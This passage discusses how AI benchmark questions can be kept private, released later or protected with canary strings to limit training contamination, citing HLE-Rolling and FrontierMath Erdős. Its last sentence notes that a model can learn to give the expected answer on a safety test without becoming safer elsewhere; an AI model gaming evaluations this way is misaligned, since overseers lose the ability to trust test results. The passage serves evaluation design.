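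Delayed release avoids some of these problems. Developers can keep a test private while they use it, then publish all the questions, answers and transcripts when they replace it. Outsiders can then check whether the old scores were reliable, and contamination no longer matters much because the questions are no longer in use. But by then a developer may have released a dangerous model, relying on a faulty test. Replacing part of the test every few months would shorten the delay, but someone has to keep writing and checking new questions. Humanity's Last Exam is due to have a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

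Publishing transcripts sooner would reveal shortcuts while a test is still in use, but it would usually reveal the questions too. Developers could release the transcripts for the public sample and let auditors read the rest. OpenAI also recommends putting published tests behind a password and adding canary strings, unusual text that lets AI developers find and remove a test from their training data. Both methods depend on AI developers' cooperation. A company that wants a higher score can ignore a canary string, and someone else may copy the questions to another website without it.

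Some tests can publish their questions safely because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses open mathematical problems, which have no complete published solution that a model could have memorised. Each problem loses this protection once someone publishes a solution. Few safety tests can work this way, because the correct response to a harmful request is usually already known, and a model can learn to give it on the test without becoming any safer elsewhere.
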